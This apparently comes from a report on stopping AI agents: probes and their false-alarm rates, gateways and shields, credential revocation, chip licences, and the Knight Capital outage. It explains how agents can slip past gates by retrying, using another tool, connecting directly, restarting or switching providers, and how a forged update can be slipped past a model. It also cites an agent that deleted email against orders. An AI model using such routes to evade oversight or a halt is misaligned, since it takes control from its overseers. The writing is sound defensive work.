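Averaging a probe's scores over a prompt of several hundred thousand tokens dilutes the signal from a short harmful passage until it is undetectable. Taking the highest running average detects the passage, but a long harmless prompt has many more chances to produce a high score by accident. The selected probe reduces both problems by comparing short stretches of text and weighting the tokens within each. It costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language-model monitor. Sending the 8% of cases where the probe's result was uncertain to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than using either alone, though with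 wide error bars.

These results cover prompts about one kind of misuse, and even the best monitors missed many attacks. The selected probe missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories.

### False alarms over a long task

A false-alarm rate that is tolerable for a chatbot can be ruinous for an agent, because an agent gives the monitor a fresh chance to be wrong at every step. If a monitor wrongly fires on a fraction p of harmless steps and each step is independent of the others, the chance that it halts a harmless task of n steps is

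1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 0.1% and n is 1,000, this is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 0.632. A monitor that correctly passes 99.9% of harmless steps would therefore halt 63% of harmless tasks of this length. The next table applies the formula to other rates, including two of those above, as if each rate applied to every step of an agent's work.

| False alarms per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
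| 0.7% (selected Gemini probe alone, short ordinary prompts) | 6.8% | 50.5% | 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 0.05% (Anthropic's system, all refusals) | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.4% |
| 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

To halt no more than 1% of harmless 1,000-step tasks, a monitor would need a false-alarm rate of about one step in 100,000. Anthropic's figure is fifty times higher, though the comparison is a little unfair because some of those refusals were presumably justified.

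Assuming that false alarms are independent probably overstates the problem for most tasks and understates it for a few, because false alarms cluster. If they came in runs of ten within the same task, an average rate of 0.1% would halt only about 10% of the 1,000-step tasks. But the halts would repeatedly affect the same people, such as security engineers, whose harmless questions set off the selected Gemini probe 6.7% of the time. An agent's program also sends the whole record back to the model at every step, so a harmless passage that triggers an input probe once may well trigger it again as soon as somebody lets the agent resume.

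The usual remedy is to have the first alarm trigger a second, more careful check instead of ending the run. This allows Anthropic's probe to be sensitive enough to fire on 5.5% of traffic. If each of those alarms ended the run, over 99% of 100-step tasks would fail. For an agent, the next stage could be to pause and ask its owner, which works as long as the questions are rare enough for the owner to read them properly.

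### Cutting reasoning short

Halting a model mid-computation also raises the question of what to do with the unfinished work. Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and a user may want to cut it short or correct it partway through. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) tested such interruptions on mathematics and programming problems with several open models, including Qwen3, GPT-OSS and Magistral. They let each model reason to the end once, then cut the reasoning at points between 10% and 90% of its length, inserted an interruption and let the model continue from there.

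In the first kind of test, the interruption closed the reasoning and required the model to answer. Accuracy mostly rose with the time the model had spent reasoning before the interruption. But when the interruption came early on hard problems, the models often kept reasoning inside the answer, for instance in code comments, and some answers were up to ten times their normal length. An instruction to stop thinking is just text to the model, even when it is a special marker. Only the serving software can end the computation, by generating no more tokens.

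A request to hurry did little harm on easy problems. On hard ones, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS sometimes dropped their reasoning almost at once and gave a wrong answer, which Wu and colleagues call panic. Accuracy on these problems fell by as much as 30%.

Models handled corrections worst. When Wu and colleagues changed a problem midway, for example by giving a variable a different range, accuracy dropped by up to 60%, and it dropped most when the correction came late. The model often treated the correction as doubtful and went back to the original problem, even though its standing instructions included a notice that updates might come. Adding a sentence in the model's own voice, saying it had verified that the update came from the user, fixed this on the easier mathematics problems but only partly on the harder ones and on programming.

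That fix is worrying because the model accepted the correction without verifying it. A sentence that makes it accept a genuine correction would presumably make it accept a forged one too. The program should check where an update comes from before the model sees it, as it should with orders to stop.

None of these tests involved agents, so how far the results apply to tool calls is unknown. A rushed tool call could do damage, unlike a wrong answer to a mathematics problem, because a program would execute it. A deployer that cuts an agent's reasoning short would do better to discard its next output than to act on it. Redirecting an agent midway looks riskier than halting it and restarting the step, even though Wu and colleagues found that an update usually needs less computation than a restart.

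### Early, but only for whoever runs the model

The best argument for stopping a system inside the model is timing. While the model is still generating a tool call, the program has nothing to execute. Halting then leaves no action from that step in progress, so nobody has to find out whether a payment went through. But the monitor has to fire in time. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as defeated if their system flagged it at any point during the answer, but for an agent, a flag after a complete tool call may be too late.

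The mechanism is also much more independent of the model than a trained disposition is, because it runs in the provider's software and doesn't need the model's cooperation. But it isn't fully independent, since the numbers it reads come from the network it monitors, and training could in principle change them.

However, it is unclear what these numbers measure. A probe detects a pattern that accompanied harm in its training examples, but that pattern may not indicate harm elsewhere. The linear probe that missed 99% of attacks in long prompts had learned a real pattern in short ones. Circuit breakers have the same problem. Zou and colleagues found that they worked best on kinds of harm close to those in the training data.

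Agents pose a more basic problem, since some of their actions are wrong only because the owner didn't authorise them. A request for help with a chemical weapon is harmful in itself, and the network plausibly represents it differently from a cookery question. Deleting an email isn't harmful in itself, and the deletions in Yue's inbox were wrong because she had told the agent to wait. If that instruction had dropped out of the record, the activations held no trace of it. None of these studies tests a probe for unauthorised actions of this kind, which are probably the most common way for an office agent to do damage.

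Access limits the method further. A deployer that rents a model from a provider can't see its activations. Similarly, Wu and colleagues couldn't run their tests properly on commercial models because the providers' interfaces don't allow interruptions in the middle of reasoning. The provider sees the activations but may not know what the deployer's staff have permitted. Someone who runs an open model on their own machines can read everything and remove any safeguard, so an internal stop offers no protection if that person is malicious.

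A halt inside the model also leaves the program running. The program receives an error or an incomplete message, and if its designers wrote it to recover from network faults, it may resend the request or send it to another provider. A provider that wants its halt to end the task has to mark it clearly as a safety stop, and the deployer has to write the program to end the run when it receives that mark.

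## Stopping a system at its actions

An AI system affects the world through a few channels. A robot uses motors to move. An agent's program sends tool calls to other services, many of which require a valid credential. Stopping the system at one of these channels blocks the action it is about to take there, whatever the model has computed.

Stopping a system at its actions can also catch mistakes that a monitor inside the model may miss. For example, a gateway between the agent and the mailbox can block deletions that the owner hasn't approved. The gateway keeps that rule outside the agent's record, so the rule can't disappear when the agent compresses the record, as Summer Yue's order to wait probably did.

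### Three requirements for a gate

The standard test for such a gate comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report on how the US Air Force could let people with different security clearances share one computer. Existing defences mostly kept outsiders out, but Anderson's panel was worried about a malicious user with a legitimate account who could run any program. An agent with a company login and a command line is in much the same position, even if its harmful actions come from error rather than malice.

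The panel proposed a reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use a file, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what that user may do. The list can take the form of a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing they might use, and entries such as "read" or "write". Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

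1. Nobody can tamper with it. Anyone who could change the mechanism could authorise anything.
2. It always runs. If some programs bypass the check, they become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the other two requirements themselves.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in every case.

The HIS 635, a commercial computer of the time, failed all three. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs had to call the operating system to read or write data, and most of the operating system ran with that check suspended. Counting the operating system as part of the monitor didn't help, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify. It also couldn't protect itself, since several teams had already broken into it in security exercises. Anderson added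 that even a failed break-in would have proved little, because the testers might have missed a flaw. Similarly, a company that tests its agent's gateway for a week and finds no way past it may have missed one.

### Testing a tool gateway

A tool gateway is software that receives an agent's tool calls and determines which to pass on. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends one, partly because it can detect repeated refusals, unusually large data requests and spikes in the rate of calls.

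Suppose a gateway blocks the expense agent from emailing a receipt to an outside address. The agent may try again, use a different tool or contact the mail server directly. It may be treating the block as an ordinary error, like the failed download that Mira worked around, rather than trying to evade control.

Retrying a refused call is harmless if the gateway applies a fixed rule, because the answer will always be the same. If a classifier decides, each new wording is another chance to get through. If the classifier wrongly passes 2% of forbidden calls and its mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of fifty attempts succeeds is about 64%. Pausing the agent after three refusals cuts the chance to about 6%.

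An AI system can get around an overly specific rule by using a different tool. For example, a ban on outside email doesn't cover a calendar invitation to an outside guest, which can carry the same text. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, calls this approval evasion and recommends attaching the rule to a capability instead of a named action. Every tool that can send data outside the company would then need the same approval. This is sound advice, but somebody has to work out what each tool can do, which is difficult for a command line because it can do almost anything.

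An agent that connects directly to the mail server skips the check, which is required to run every time. The deployer can close that route by keeping the mail password in the gateway, where the agent's program can't read it, and by blocking all network traffic that doesn't go through the gateway. Tools that run on the provider's servers bypass the gateway, so the deployer has to leave them out.

The gateway is protected against tampering only if it runs on a separate machine, or at least under a separate account that the agent's program can't use. The agent's permitted tools, including any that edit files, must also be unable to change the gateway's rules.

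The requirement that the mechanism be small is the hardest to meet. Engineers can thoroughly test a rule that refuses payments above $500, but not a gateway that has to predict what an arbitrary command will do or one that relies on another language model's assessment. Narrow tools with a few well-defined fields make a verifiable gate possible, but they also make the agent less useful, and companies that want a coding agent will often refuse to give up the command line.

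### Blocking and replacing signals in a robot

A gate can block an action or replace it with another. Robot designers worked out this distinction in the 1980s. *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) describes an MIT robot controlled by layers running at the same time. The lowest layer avoided collisions, the next made the robot wander, and a third, still incomplete, sent it to explore distant places it could see.

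Each layer contained small modules that sent messages to one another along wires. An extra wire could interfere with a module in two ways:

- Inhibition acts on a module's output. It blocks the module's messages for a set time, and those messages are lost.
- Suppression acts on a module's input. It blocks the usual messages for a set time and feeds in others instead.

Inhibiting the command to a motor therefore withholds it, while suppressing it is an override.

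On a later walking robot, Brooks made both kinds of interference last two clock ticks of about 0.04 seconds each, so a module has to keep sending signals to keep control. If it fails, the original signal gets through again in less than a tenth of a second. This suited Brooks, because a robot whose exploring layer had failed could still wander and avoid obstacles. But if the module that orders a stop crashes, the robot starts moving again. A safer design lets the motors run only while they keep receiving permission, so that the robot stops if the module sending it crashes.

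Priority between the layers also matters. In Brooks's robot, higher layers override lower ones, so a module in the wandering layer can replace the commands of the module that moves the robot away from nearby obstacles. But a separate module in the lowest layer halts forward motion when something is directly ahead, and none of the overrides that Brooks describes blocks its signal. This module is a crude last check close to the motors, where such a check is most useful.

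The robot also shows that a safety reflex can give strangers control. Two people could herd it through a doorway by walking towards it. Similarly, if an agent stops whenever it meets a certain pattern, anyone who can produce that pattern can stop it.

### Simplex and shielding

The Simplex arrangement, which control engineers developed in the 1990s, pairs a complex controller with a simple one. The complex controller, which may be a learned model, normally drives the machine. A switch hands control to the simple controller before the machine reaches a state from which it could not recover. Engineers then have to verify only the simple controller and the switch, so the complex controller can remain opaque.

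The difficulty is deciding when to switch. Imagine a cart on a track that ends at a cliff. In each step the cart can change its speed by at most 1, and it then moves as many cells as its new speed. If it brakes as hard as it can from speed v, it covers

(v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 = v(v − 1)/2

more cells before it stands still. At speed 3 this is 3 cells, so a cart with only 2 cells left will go over the edge whatever anyone does. The next table shows how much track a cart at speed 3 needs for each possible action to be safe.

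| Action at speed 3 | Cells moved in this step | Cells needed to stop afterwards | Track needed in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up to 4 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Stay at 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Slow to 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

With 8 cells left, the cart can safely keep its speed but not accelerate, and with 5 left it has to brake. If the complex controller signals the cart to accelerate with 8 cells left, a Simplex switch transfers control to the braking controller.

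Shielding applies the same reasoning to single actions and calculates the limits automatically. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), a designer must supply a safety rule and a coarse model of how the environment can respond to each action. The rule is written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. The paper's examples include never letting the level in a water tank fall below 1 litre and keeping a valve open for at least three seconds once it opens.

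An algorithm then treats the problem as a game in which the environment may make any move that the model allows and the system has to reply. It starts with the set W₀ of all states that don't themselves break the rule, and repeatedly removes states from which the environment could force a violation:

Wₖ₊₁ = { q in Wₖ : for every move x of the environment, some action a leads from q to a state in Wₖ }

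Once a round removes no more states, the system can stay safe indefinitely from any state that remains. For the cart, the first round removes states in which the next step is certain to take it over the edge, and later rounds remove earlier states in which it is already too late to brake. The shield allows exactly the actions that lead to a remaining state, so it interferes as little as possible if its model is accurate.

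Alshiekh and colleagues describe placing the shield either before or after the learning system chooses an action. A shield before the choice gives the system a list of safe actions. With the cart at speed 3 and 8 cells left, the list contains "stay at 3" and "slow to 2". A shield after the choice lets the system choose freely and replaces an unsafe action with a safe one. Apart from what each arrangement teaches the learner, the shield after the choice is more independent of the learner's software, because it checks the command on its way to the motors, whereas a list works only if the software keeps to it.

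The guarantee holds from the first step of training, regardless of how badly the learner behaves or how it works internally. The amount of computation needed to build the shield depends on the safety rule and the coarse model, so details of the environment that don't affect the rule don't increase it.

The weak point is the model. If the track is wet and the cart needs two steps to lose one unit of speed, the stopping distances in the table are too low, and so are the totals. A shield that relies on them can approve a fatal action. A designer can include slow braking among the environment's possible moves, but has to think of it first. Recent work tries to loosen these demands. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) deals with guarantees in terms of probability, and *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) with learning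 the model. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a mathematical model in which each action leads to the next state with some probability.)

Nobody has a comparable model of how a company's customers, banks and suppliers respond to an office agent. But a gate for tool calls often needs less foresight, because refusing a call usually leaves things as they were. The cart can't refuse to move. For an office agent, a rule about the order of events may be enough, for instance that no message leaves the company once the agent has read a confidential file. In temporal logic this is

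G (read → G ¬send)

where G means "at every step from now on" and ¬ means "not". A gateway can enforce it by remembering one fact, whether the agent has read such a file. A rule this simple is small enough to verify. It also stops a sequence of actions that are each permitted separately, which a gateway that judges every call in isolation can't do.

### Seven points and six responses

Tallam builds a much larger system around rules of this kind. A reasoning plane judges each proposed action based on the agent's plan, its earlier actions and the chain of people and agents that gave it the task, and four other planes enforce the decision. The network plane controls which services the agent can reach, and the identity plane issues its credentials. The endpoint plane checks the machine on which the action runs, and the data plane limits which records the agent can see. If a plane that must confirm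 an action can't enforce its part of the decision, the action does not go ahead.

The reasoning plane can intervene at seven mediation points:

1. Plan formation, when the agent settles on a series of steps.
2. Context retrieval, when it fetches documents or other material.
3. Tool selection, when it chooses a tool.
4. Argument generation, when it has filled in the details of the call but not sent it.
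5. Action commit, when the call leaves the system.
6. Output return, when the result comes back.
7. Audit emission, when the system seals its record of what happened.

Action commit is the last point where a refusal leaves nothing to undo. Most existing controls act there because the tool interface is there. Tallam considers plan formation the most powerful point but concedes that current agent software offers the least explicit access to it. In many agents, the plan exists only as text the model is about to generate.

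At each point the reasoning plane can let the agent continue or choose one of six interruption primitives, basic kinds of intervention that it can also combine:

- **Pause** suspends the agent until a condition holds or an optional time limit runs out.
- **Escalate** sends the decision to a person or a system with more authority and waits for the reply.
- **Narrow** lets the agent continue with fewer permissions.
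- **Modify** rewrites the proposed action before it takes effect, for instance by replacing a customer's real account number with a stand-in code.
- **Defer** holds an action until something else has happened, such as a security check on the machine, and reconsiders if a deadline passes.
- **Rollback** returns the agent to an earlier checkpoint and tries to reverse what it has done since.

Pause and Defer look almost identical, but they differ when the time limit expires. Tallam defines Pause so that the agent resumes at that point, whether or not the condition holds. As with Brooks's inhibition, the default is for action to resume. An operator who pauses an agent because something looks wrong should leave out the time limit or use Escalate.

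The list also has no command that ends the run. Tallam represents an ordinary refusal as a pause that never ends. This works in theory, but an agent paused forever may still have valid credentials, and somebody could resume it by mistake.

Rollback would be the most useful safeguard if it worked reliably, but it is the hardest to implement. Tallam requires explicit permission for any action that the system can't reverse, such as sending an email.

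The evidence for the architecture is still limited. A trial version of the deciding component took less than ten microseconds per decision, not counting other checks. Tallam estimates that identity checks take tens of milliseconds and that detailed data checks can take seconds. Tallam leaves a test of the full system on live agents to future work.

The architecture also fits poorly with Anderson's requirement that the mechanism be small. A component that checks whole plans against a history and a chain of delegation is much harder to verify than a memory check, and Tallam argues for its safety properties but does not formally prove them. A deployer could still use it, but it would be safer to keep a few simple rules in a separate gate at action commit, in case the larger component makes a mistake.

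### Blocking a call, withdrawing a tool, revoking a credential

An operator who wants to stop an agent at its actions usually has three measures available.

| Measure | How fast it works | What it covers | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block one call | Before the call leaves | That call | Retries and other tools |
| Withdraw a tool | From the next call | Every use of the tool through the gateway | Other tools with the same effect, and direct connections to the service |
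| Revoke a credential | At once if the service checks it at every use, otherwise when the current token expires | Every route that uses the credential | Cached tokens, second accounts and other agents' credentials |

None of them recalls an action in flight.

Withdrawing a tool takes two steps. The program removes it from the list it sends to the model, and the gateway refuses any further calls to it. The second step is necessary because the agent's record still contains earlier uses of the tool, and the model may try to call it again.

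Revocation is the most independent of the three because the service enforces it on its own computers, so it works even if the agent has found a way around the gateway. How quickly it works depends on the service. Some services look up a credential on every call. Others save that lookup by issuing a signed token and accepting it until it expires. Revocation then prevents the agent from getting a new token, but a token it already has continues to work until it expires. At an assumed 20 calls a minute, a one-hour token could allow up to 1,200 more calls, and a five-minute token up to 100.

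Short credential lifetimes limit the damage even when nobody notices a problem. Sherlock told IT Brew that he recommends time-bound credentials so that agents "don't operate in perpetuity". The drawback is that if the system issuing the credentials fails, every agent stops soon afterward.

Revocation also requires the agent to have its own identity. If the agent logs in as the employee who started it, revoking the credential locks out the employee too. Sherlock advises giving each agent an identity separate from the employee's. Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert suggests first listing all agents, then assigning an identity to each one's work, so that administrators can withdraw an agent's access through their cloud provider's existing controls.

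Second accounts are harder to deal with. An agent may have read a password in a file or opened an account during an earlier task. It may also have delegated part of its work to another agent. Tallam limits the last of these by allowing an agent to pass on only permissions that it has itself. If K₀ is the set of permissions of the person who started the task and K₁ to Kₙ are those of the agents along the chain, the last agent can use only

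K₀ ∩ K₁ ∩ … ∩ Kₙ

which is the set of permissions that all of them share. If the employee and the first agent can read and send but the second agent can only read, the second agent can't send anything, whatever the first one asks of it.

But Tallam's chain records the permissions each member had when it delegated the task, and by design it doesn't reflect any the member has lost since. Taken literally, this means that removing an employee's access doesn't stop agents already working on the employee's behalf. They keep their permissions until the delegation expires or someone narrows it, so an administrator has to revoke each delegation separately or wait for the longest one to expire.

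It makes sense to use the measures together. The gateway can block calls immediately while the administrator revokes the credentials, and it should keep blocking them until the last cached token expires.

### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, an automated trading system at Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, sent millions of unwanted orders to the stock market in 45 minutes. It was ordinary software that didn't learn or resist being stopped, so the case shows how hard it can be to stop a system even without those complications. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order settling its charges against the firm, which neither admitted nor denied the findings.

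The faulty component was a router called SMARS. It received customers' orders, called parent orders, and split them into smaller child orders that it sent to exchanges. Power Peg, an old function in the router, originally used a counter to stop sending child orders when the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it in place. In 2005, Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the software without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

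In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the signal that had once activated Power Peg. A technician copied the code to seven of the eight servers but not the eighth. When trading opened on 1 August, customers' orders with that signal activated Power Peg on the eighth server. It kept sending child orders because it could not detect that the parent orders were complete.

While processing 212 customer orders, the system made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, an average of about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute the router stayed connected.

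Knight could have blocked the orders at several places.

- **At the router's exit.** A check that compared outgoing orders with incoming ones would have found child orders for parent orders that were already complete. Another part of Knight's system had that information but didn't pass it to the router.
- **At a limit on the firm's total exposure.** The unwanted trades accumulated in an account with a limit of $2 million, but nothing connected that limit to the router. Had the positions grown at a steady rate, they would have passed $2 million within the first second.
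- **At the connection to the market.** Staff could have disconnected the router without knowing what was wrong with it.

Knight had checks against erroneous orders, but most of them came before the router, so they examined the 212 correct parent orders and not the millions of faulty child orders that the router sent. In Anderson's terms, the system did not invoke the checks on the output that mattered. One price limit covered child orders, but not when the parent order had arrived before the market opened, as these 212 had. The main risk-monitoring tool relied on people watching a screen that didn't display the limits, and the tool fell behind when trading was heavy.

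Then the staff intervened in the wrong place. While the router was still connected and trading, they looked for the fault and removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly. Those servers still had the old Power Peg function, so new customer orders activated it there as well.

The mistake is understandable, since the new code was the most recent change and engineers often undo the last change when a system fails. Unlike that repair, disconnecting the router did not depend on a correct diagnosis. The SEC found that Knight lacked adequate procedures for such an incident and needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

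Knight paid a $12 million penalty to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under a 2010 rule on brokers' access to markets. The rule requires controls against erroneous and duplicate orders, and the SEC faulted Knight for having no adequate control immediately before its orders reached the market.

Disconnecting the router would also have forced legitimate customers to wait or go elsewhere. It normally handled about 1% of all trading in listed US shares. A check at the exit could have stopped the surplus orders and let the rest through, but Knight would have had to build it before that morning.

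## Stopping the program, the servers, the chips and the power

Knight Capital could have stopped its losses by disconnecting a router it owned. A company that deploys an AI agent usually owns only part of the equipment. The agent's program may run on a rented server and its model on another firm's servers, and other companies supply the processors and electricity. Perez identifies six places where someone can halt such an agent.

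| Site | What a halt achieves | Where it fails | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | It produces no further output | The program may still carry out instructions it already has | Model provider |
| Interfaces to tools and services | The agent loses a tool | The program may retry, switch tools or take another route | Deployer |
| The program's server | The program stops running there | It can start again elsewhere | Deployer or cloud operator |
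| The model's servers | The model answers no more requests | The program keeps running, with tool calls already issued | Model provider |
| The processors | Anyone denied access can't compute on them | Export controls govern who acquires chips, not how owners use them | Chip maker or regulator |
| The power supply | The equipment stops | Logs may be corrupted, and effects elsewhere remain | Utility or data centre |

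Perez's list leaves out the system's inputs and divides the machinery more finely than the five places in the first section. He calls the list incomplete and mentions in a footnote that the channel agents use to communicate is another place to interrupt them. The model and its servers also overlap, because a provider stops a hosted model's output through software on its own servers. In practice, they differ in whether the provider cuts off one answer or closes the whole service.

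### The program's server

Summer Yue stopped her agent by killing its processes on a Mac mini. On a company's servers, an agent killed this way may not stay stopped. Companies often run long-lived programs under a supervisor, software that restarts anything that crashes. A killed agent looks like a crashed one, so the supervisor may restart it within seconds. The operator has to set the number of permitted copies to zero before killing the program.

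The program may also have started other processes, such as a script that moves thousands of files, and these can keep running after the program stops. Shutting down the server ends them too, but not the jobs the agent has handed to other machines. If the agent's record is in shared storage, a colleague or a scheduled job can restart the program on another server from the point where it stopped, so the operator has to lock the record as well.

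Many agents run in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares its hardware with others. An operator can freeze the virtual machine, which halts everything inside it and keeps its memory intact as evidence. Freezing the machine is a better first step than deleting it, provided nothing outside depends on a quick reply from it.

Few organisations seem to have practised any of this. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, in which 79% of organisations had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks had forecast 60%.

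### When different firms run the program and the model

Suppose the expense agent from the first section has 200 receipts left to submit and starts charging them to the wrong account. Its program runs on the employer's server, and its model runs on a provider's server.

If the employer shuts down its server, the server sends no more claims. The model remains available to other users and programs, including a second copy of the program on an employee's laptop. The model keeps no memory of the task that would need to be erased.

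If the provider stops answering instead, the program keeps running. The last instruction it received from the model may have been to run a script that submits all 200 claims, and the script can finish without the model. The program sends another request and receives an error only after the script has finished. It may then try again or switch to another provider.

Each firm also sees only part of the activity. The provider has the account and the text of the requests, while the employer can see which claims went through. Someone has to combine this information, and Perez found no legal instrument requiring firms that share a deployment to help each other stop it. The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers on technical access and assistance, but only for complying with the Act.

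Voluntary cooperation has worked before, with some strain. Antivirus companies, internet service providers and domain name registries worked together to contain Conficker, a computer worm that began spreading in November 2008. Perez quotes a participant who said the coalition "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

### Cutting the link between them

A deployer can avoid some of this dependence by cutting the connection between the program and the model. In interim advice of 20 August 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommended being able to do this. According to Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately, and stopping its process may not be enough. They also need controls that quickly restrict its network access and interrupt its communication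 with the infrastructure that runs its model.

Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the agency also advises separating the agent's execution from the inference services (the servers that run the model) where possible. With this separation, the deployer can block the connection between them at its own firewall, without waiting for the provider. The program then gets no new output from the model, but the script with the 200 claims continues, so the deployer still has to stop the server it runs on. Any tool that runs on the provider's side, such as web search, may also keep working until the current request ends.

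Cutting a program's connection to its model stops the agent only if the program has no other way to reach a model. On a server with open internet access, a program blocked from one provider can still reach the others. The NCSC recommends denying network access by default and listing the permitted connections. Removing the model's address from such a list cuts the agent off.

Turner describes four levels of these network restrictions, from unrestricted access to no external network at all, with the model hosted locally. At the strictest level, the organisation controls both the program and the model and can halt them without anyone's help. But then no provider can step in if the organisation fails to notice a problem or doesn't want to stop. This seems a good trade only if the organisation is careful and well-intentioned.

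The NCSC also encourages organisations to make agents' traffic easy to attribute, for instance by using internet addresses that a third party can look up. A victim in Hugging Face's position could then use the address to find the firm able to stop the program. This works only while the agent's traffic leaves through those addresses, which is least certain after an escape.

### Closing the model to its users

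A large provider typically runs a model on many machines and routes requests around any that fail, so switching off one machine does little to stop the model. The useful control is the software that admits requests. It can block one account, one kind of request or all requests, but it can distinguish between users only by the information it has about them.

The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 illustrates this limit. Anthropic's classifiers already sorted Fable 5's traffic by subject, diverting requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. But the order covered foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, and an internet address doesn't show a user's nationality. So everyone lost access to a service that, by Perez's account, hundreds of millions of people used.

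According to an Axios headline cited by Perez, Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable down. That is very quick for a government decision about a commercial product, but slow for a running agent, which could make 1,800 tool calls in that time at the earlier assumed rate of 20 a minute.

Outsiders cannot easily judge whether the order was justified, because the government published neither the directive nor a specific national-security finding. Anthropic objected that the method of bypassing its safeguards was narrow and already known, that nobody had shown any harm, and that other public models had comparable capabilities. If the last point is right, the withdrawal would not have stopped a determined user for long, because that person could have connected the same program to a competitor's model.

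Businesses that rely on a model have good reasons to prepare to switch providers. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warned in ITPro that a model's sudden disappearance could disrupt workflows overnight, and he advised companies to look for alternative models and avoid unnecessary dependence on one provider. But a program that switches providers automatically could undo a safety stop. If providers identify which stops are for safety, a deployer can automate the switch for ordinary outages and require a person to approve it after a safety stop.

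### Processors that need a licence

The halts described so far all depend on an operator who is willing to stop or can be forced to. For other cases, researchers have proposed building a stop into the processors, and Perez's notes cite several versions. Aarne, Fist and Withers (2024), in *Secure, Governable Chips*, propose a security module that ties the chip's operation to a licence key that the owner has to renew periodically. Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe firmware (the low-level software that controls a chip) that would need occasional authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator. Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) covers switches in the hardware itself, and Ansari (2026) classifies such mechanisms by how feasible they are for regulation and for verifying treaties.

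A licence of this kind could work as follows.

1. The manufacturer stores a public key in each chip. With it, the chip can verify the licensing authority's digital signature but can't produce one.
2. The chip starts with a fixed allowance of running time or computation and counts it down.
3. Before the allowance runs out, the chip generates a random number and sends it to the authority with its own identity.
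4. If the authority decides to renew, it signs a licence containing that number, the chip's identity and a new allowance.
5. The chip verifies the signature and checks that the number matches. An old licence, or one for another chip, fails this check.
6. With a valid licence, the chip resets its counter. Without one, it stops when the allowance reaches zero.

As Perez points out, licensing a chip reverses the default, because the chip stops operating unless somebody renews its license. An operator could block an order to switch off by unplugging the network cable, but disconnecting a licensed chip from the network only prevents the renewal, so the chip still stops. A robot whose motors run only while they keep receiving permission works on the same principle.

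The drawback is delay, because after the authority stops renewing licences, each chip continues until its current one expires. If licences last for a time T and their expiry dates are evenly spread, the share of chips that have stopped after a time t is t/T. If chips renew only at the last moment, an accidental outage of length t at the licensing authority would stop the same share. The table applies this formula to 100,000 chips.

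| Licence length | Longest wait for a chip to stop | Average wait | Renewals per second | Chips that a one-hour outage stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 30 minutes | 28 | 100% |
| 1 day | 1 day | 12 hours | 1.2 | 4.2% |
| 30 days | 30 days | 15 days | 0.04 | 0.14% |

An office could easily handle 28 requests a second, but a licence short enough to stop a dangerous system quickly would make every data centre depend on that office almost never failing. Renewing halfway through the licence would let chips survive outages of up to half its length, but it would raise the average wait for chips to stop after renewals are refused from half the licence to three-quarters of it. All of these delays are too long for an agent that does its damage in minutes. Licences are better suited to halting a long training run or an operator who has ignored every other order.

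A chip-level stop is also coarse. A rogue agent may share a chip with a hospital's booking system, and the processor, which performs arithmetic for both, has no simple way to distinguish them. Stopping only the agent would require information from the software running above the chip, which an uncooperative operator would control.

These licences remain proposals, and Perez found no legal instrument in force that covers the computing hardware of a running system. Export controls apply when somebody acquires a chip. The nearest commercial product in the coverage is Nvidia's Sentry, launched on 28 September 2026, which IT Brew describes as hardware-level protection that aims to monitor and quarantine agents that leave their boundaries. Sentry is for an owner who wants to stop an agent, whereas a licence is meant to work against the owner.

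**Stolen keys.** Anyone who steals the authority's signing key can license any chip indefinitely. The authority could require signatures from, say, three of five separate offices, so that one theft isn't enough. It would also need a way to replace a compromised key in chips that customers already have, and an attacker could try to exploit that mechanism. If the chips also accepted a direct order to switch off, a thief could do worse by shutting down every chip at once. Relying only on license expiry avoids that risk, but the owner still has physical possession of the chip and time to look for a way around the check. Spreading many copies of the check through the circuit would make that harder.

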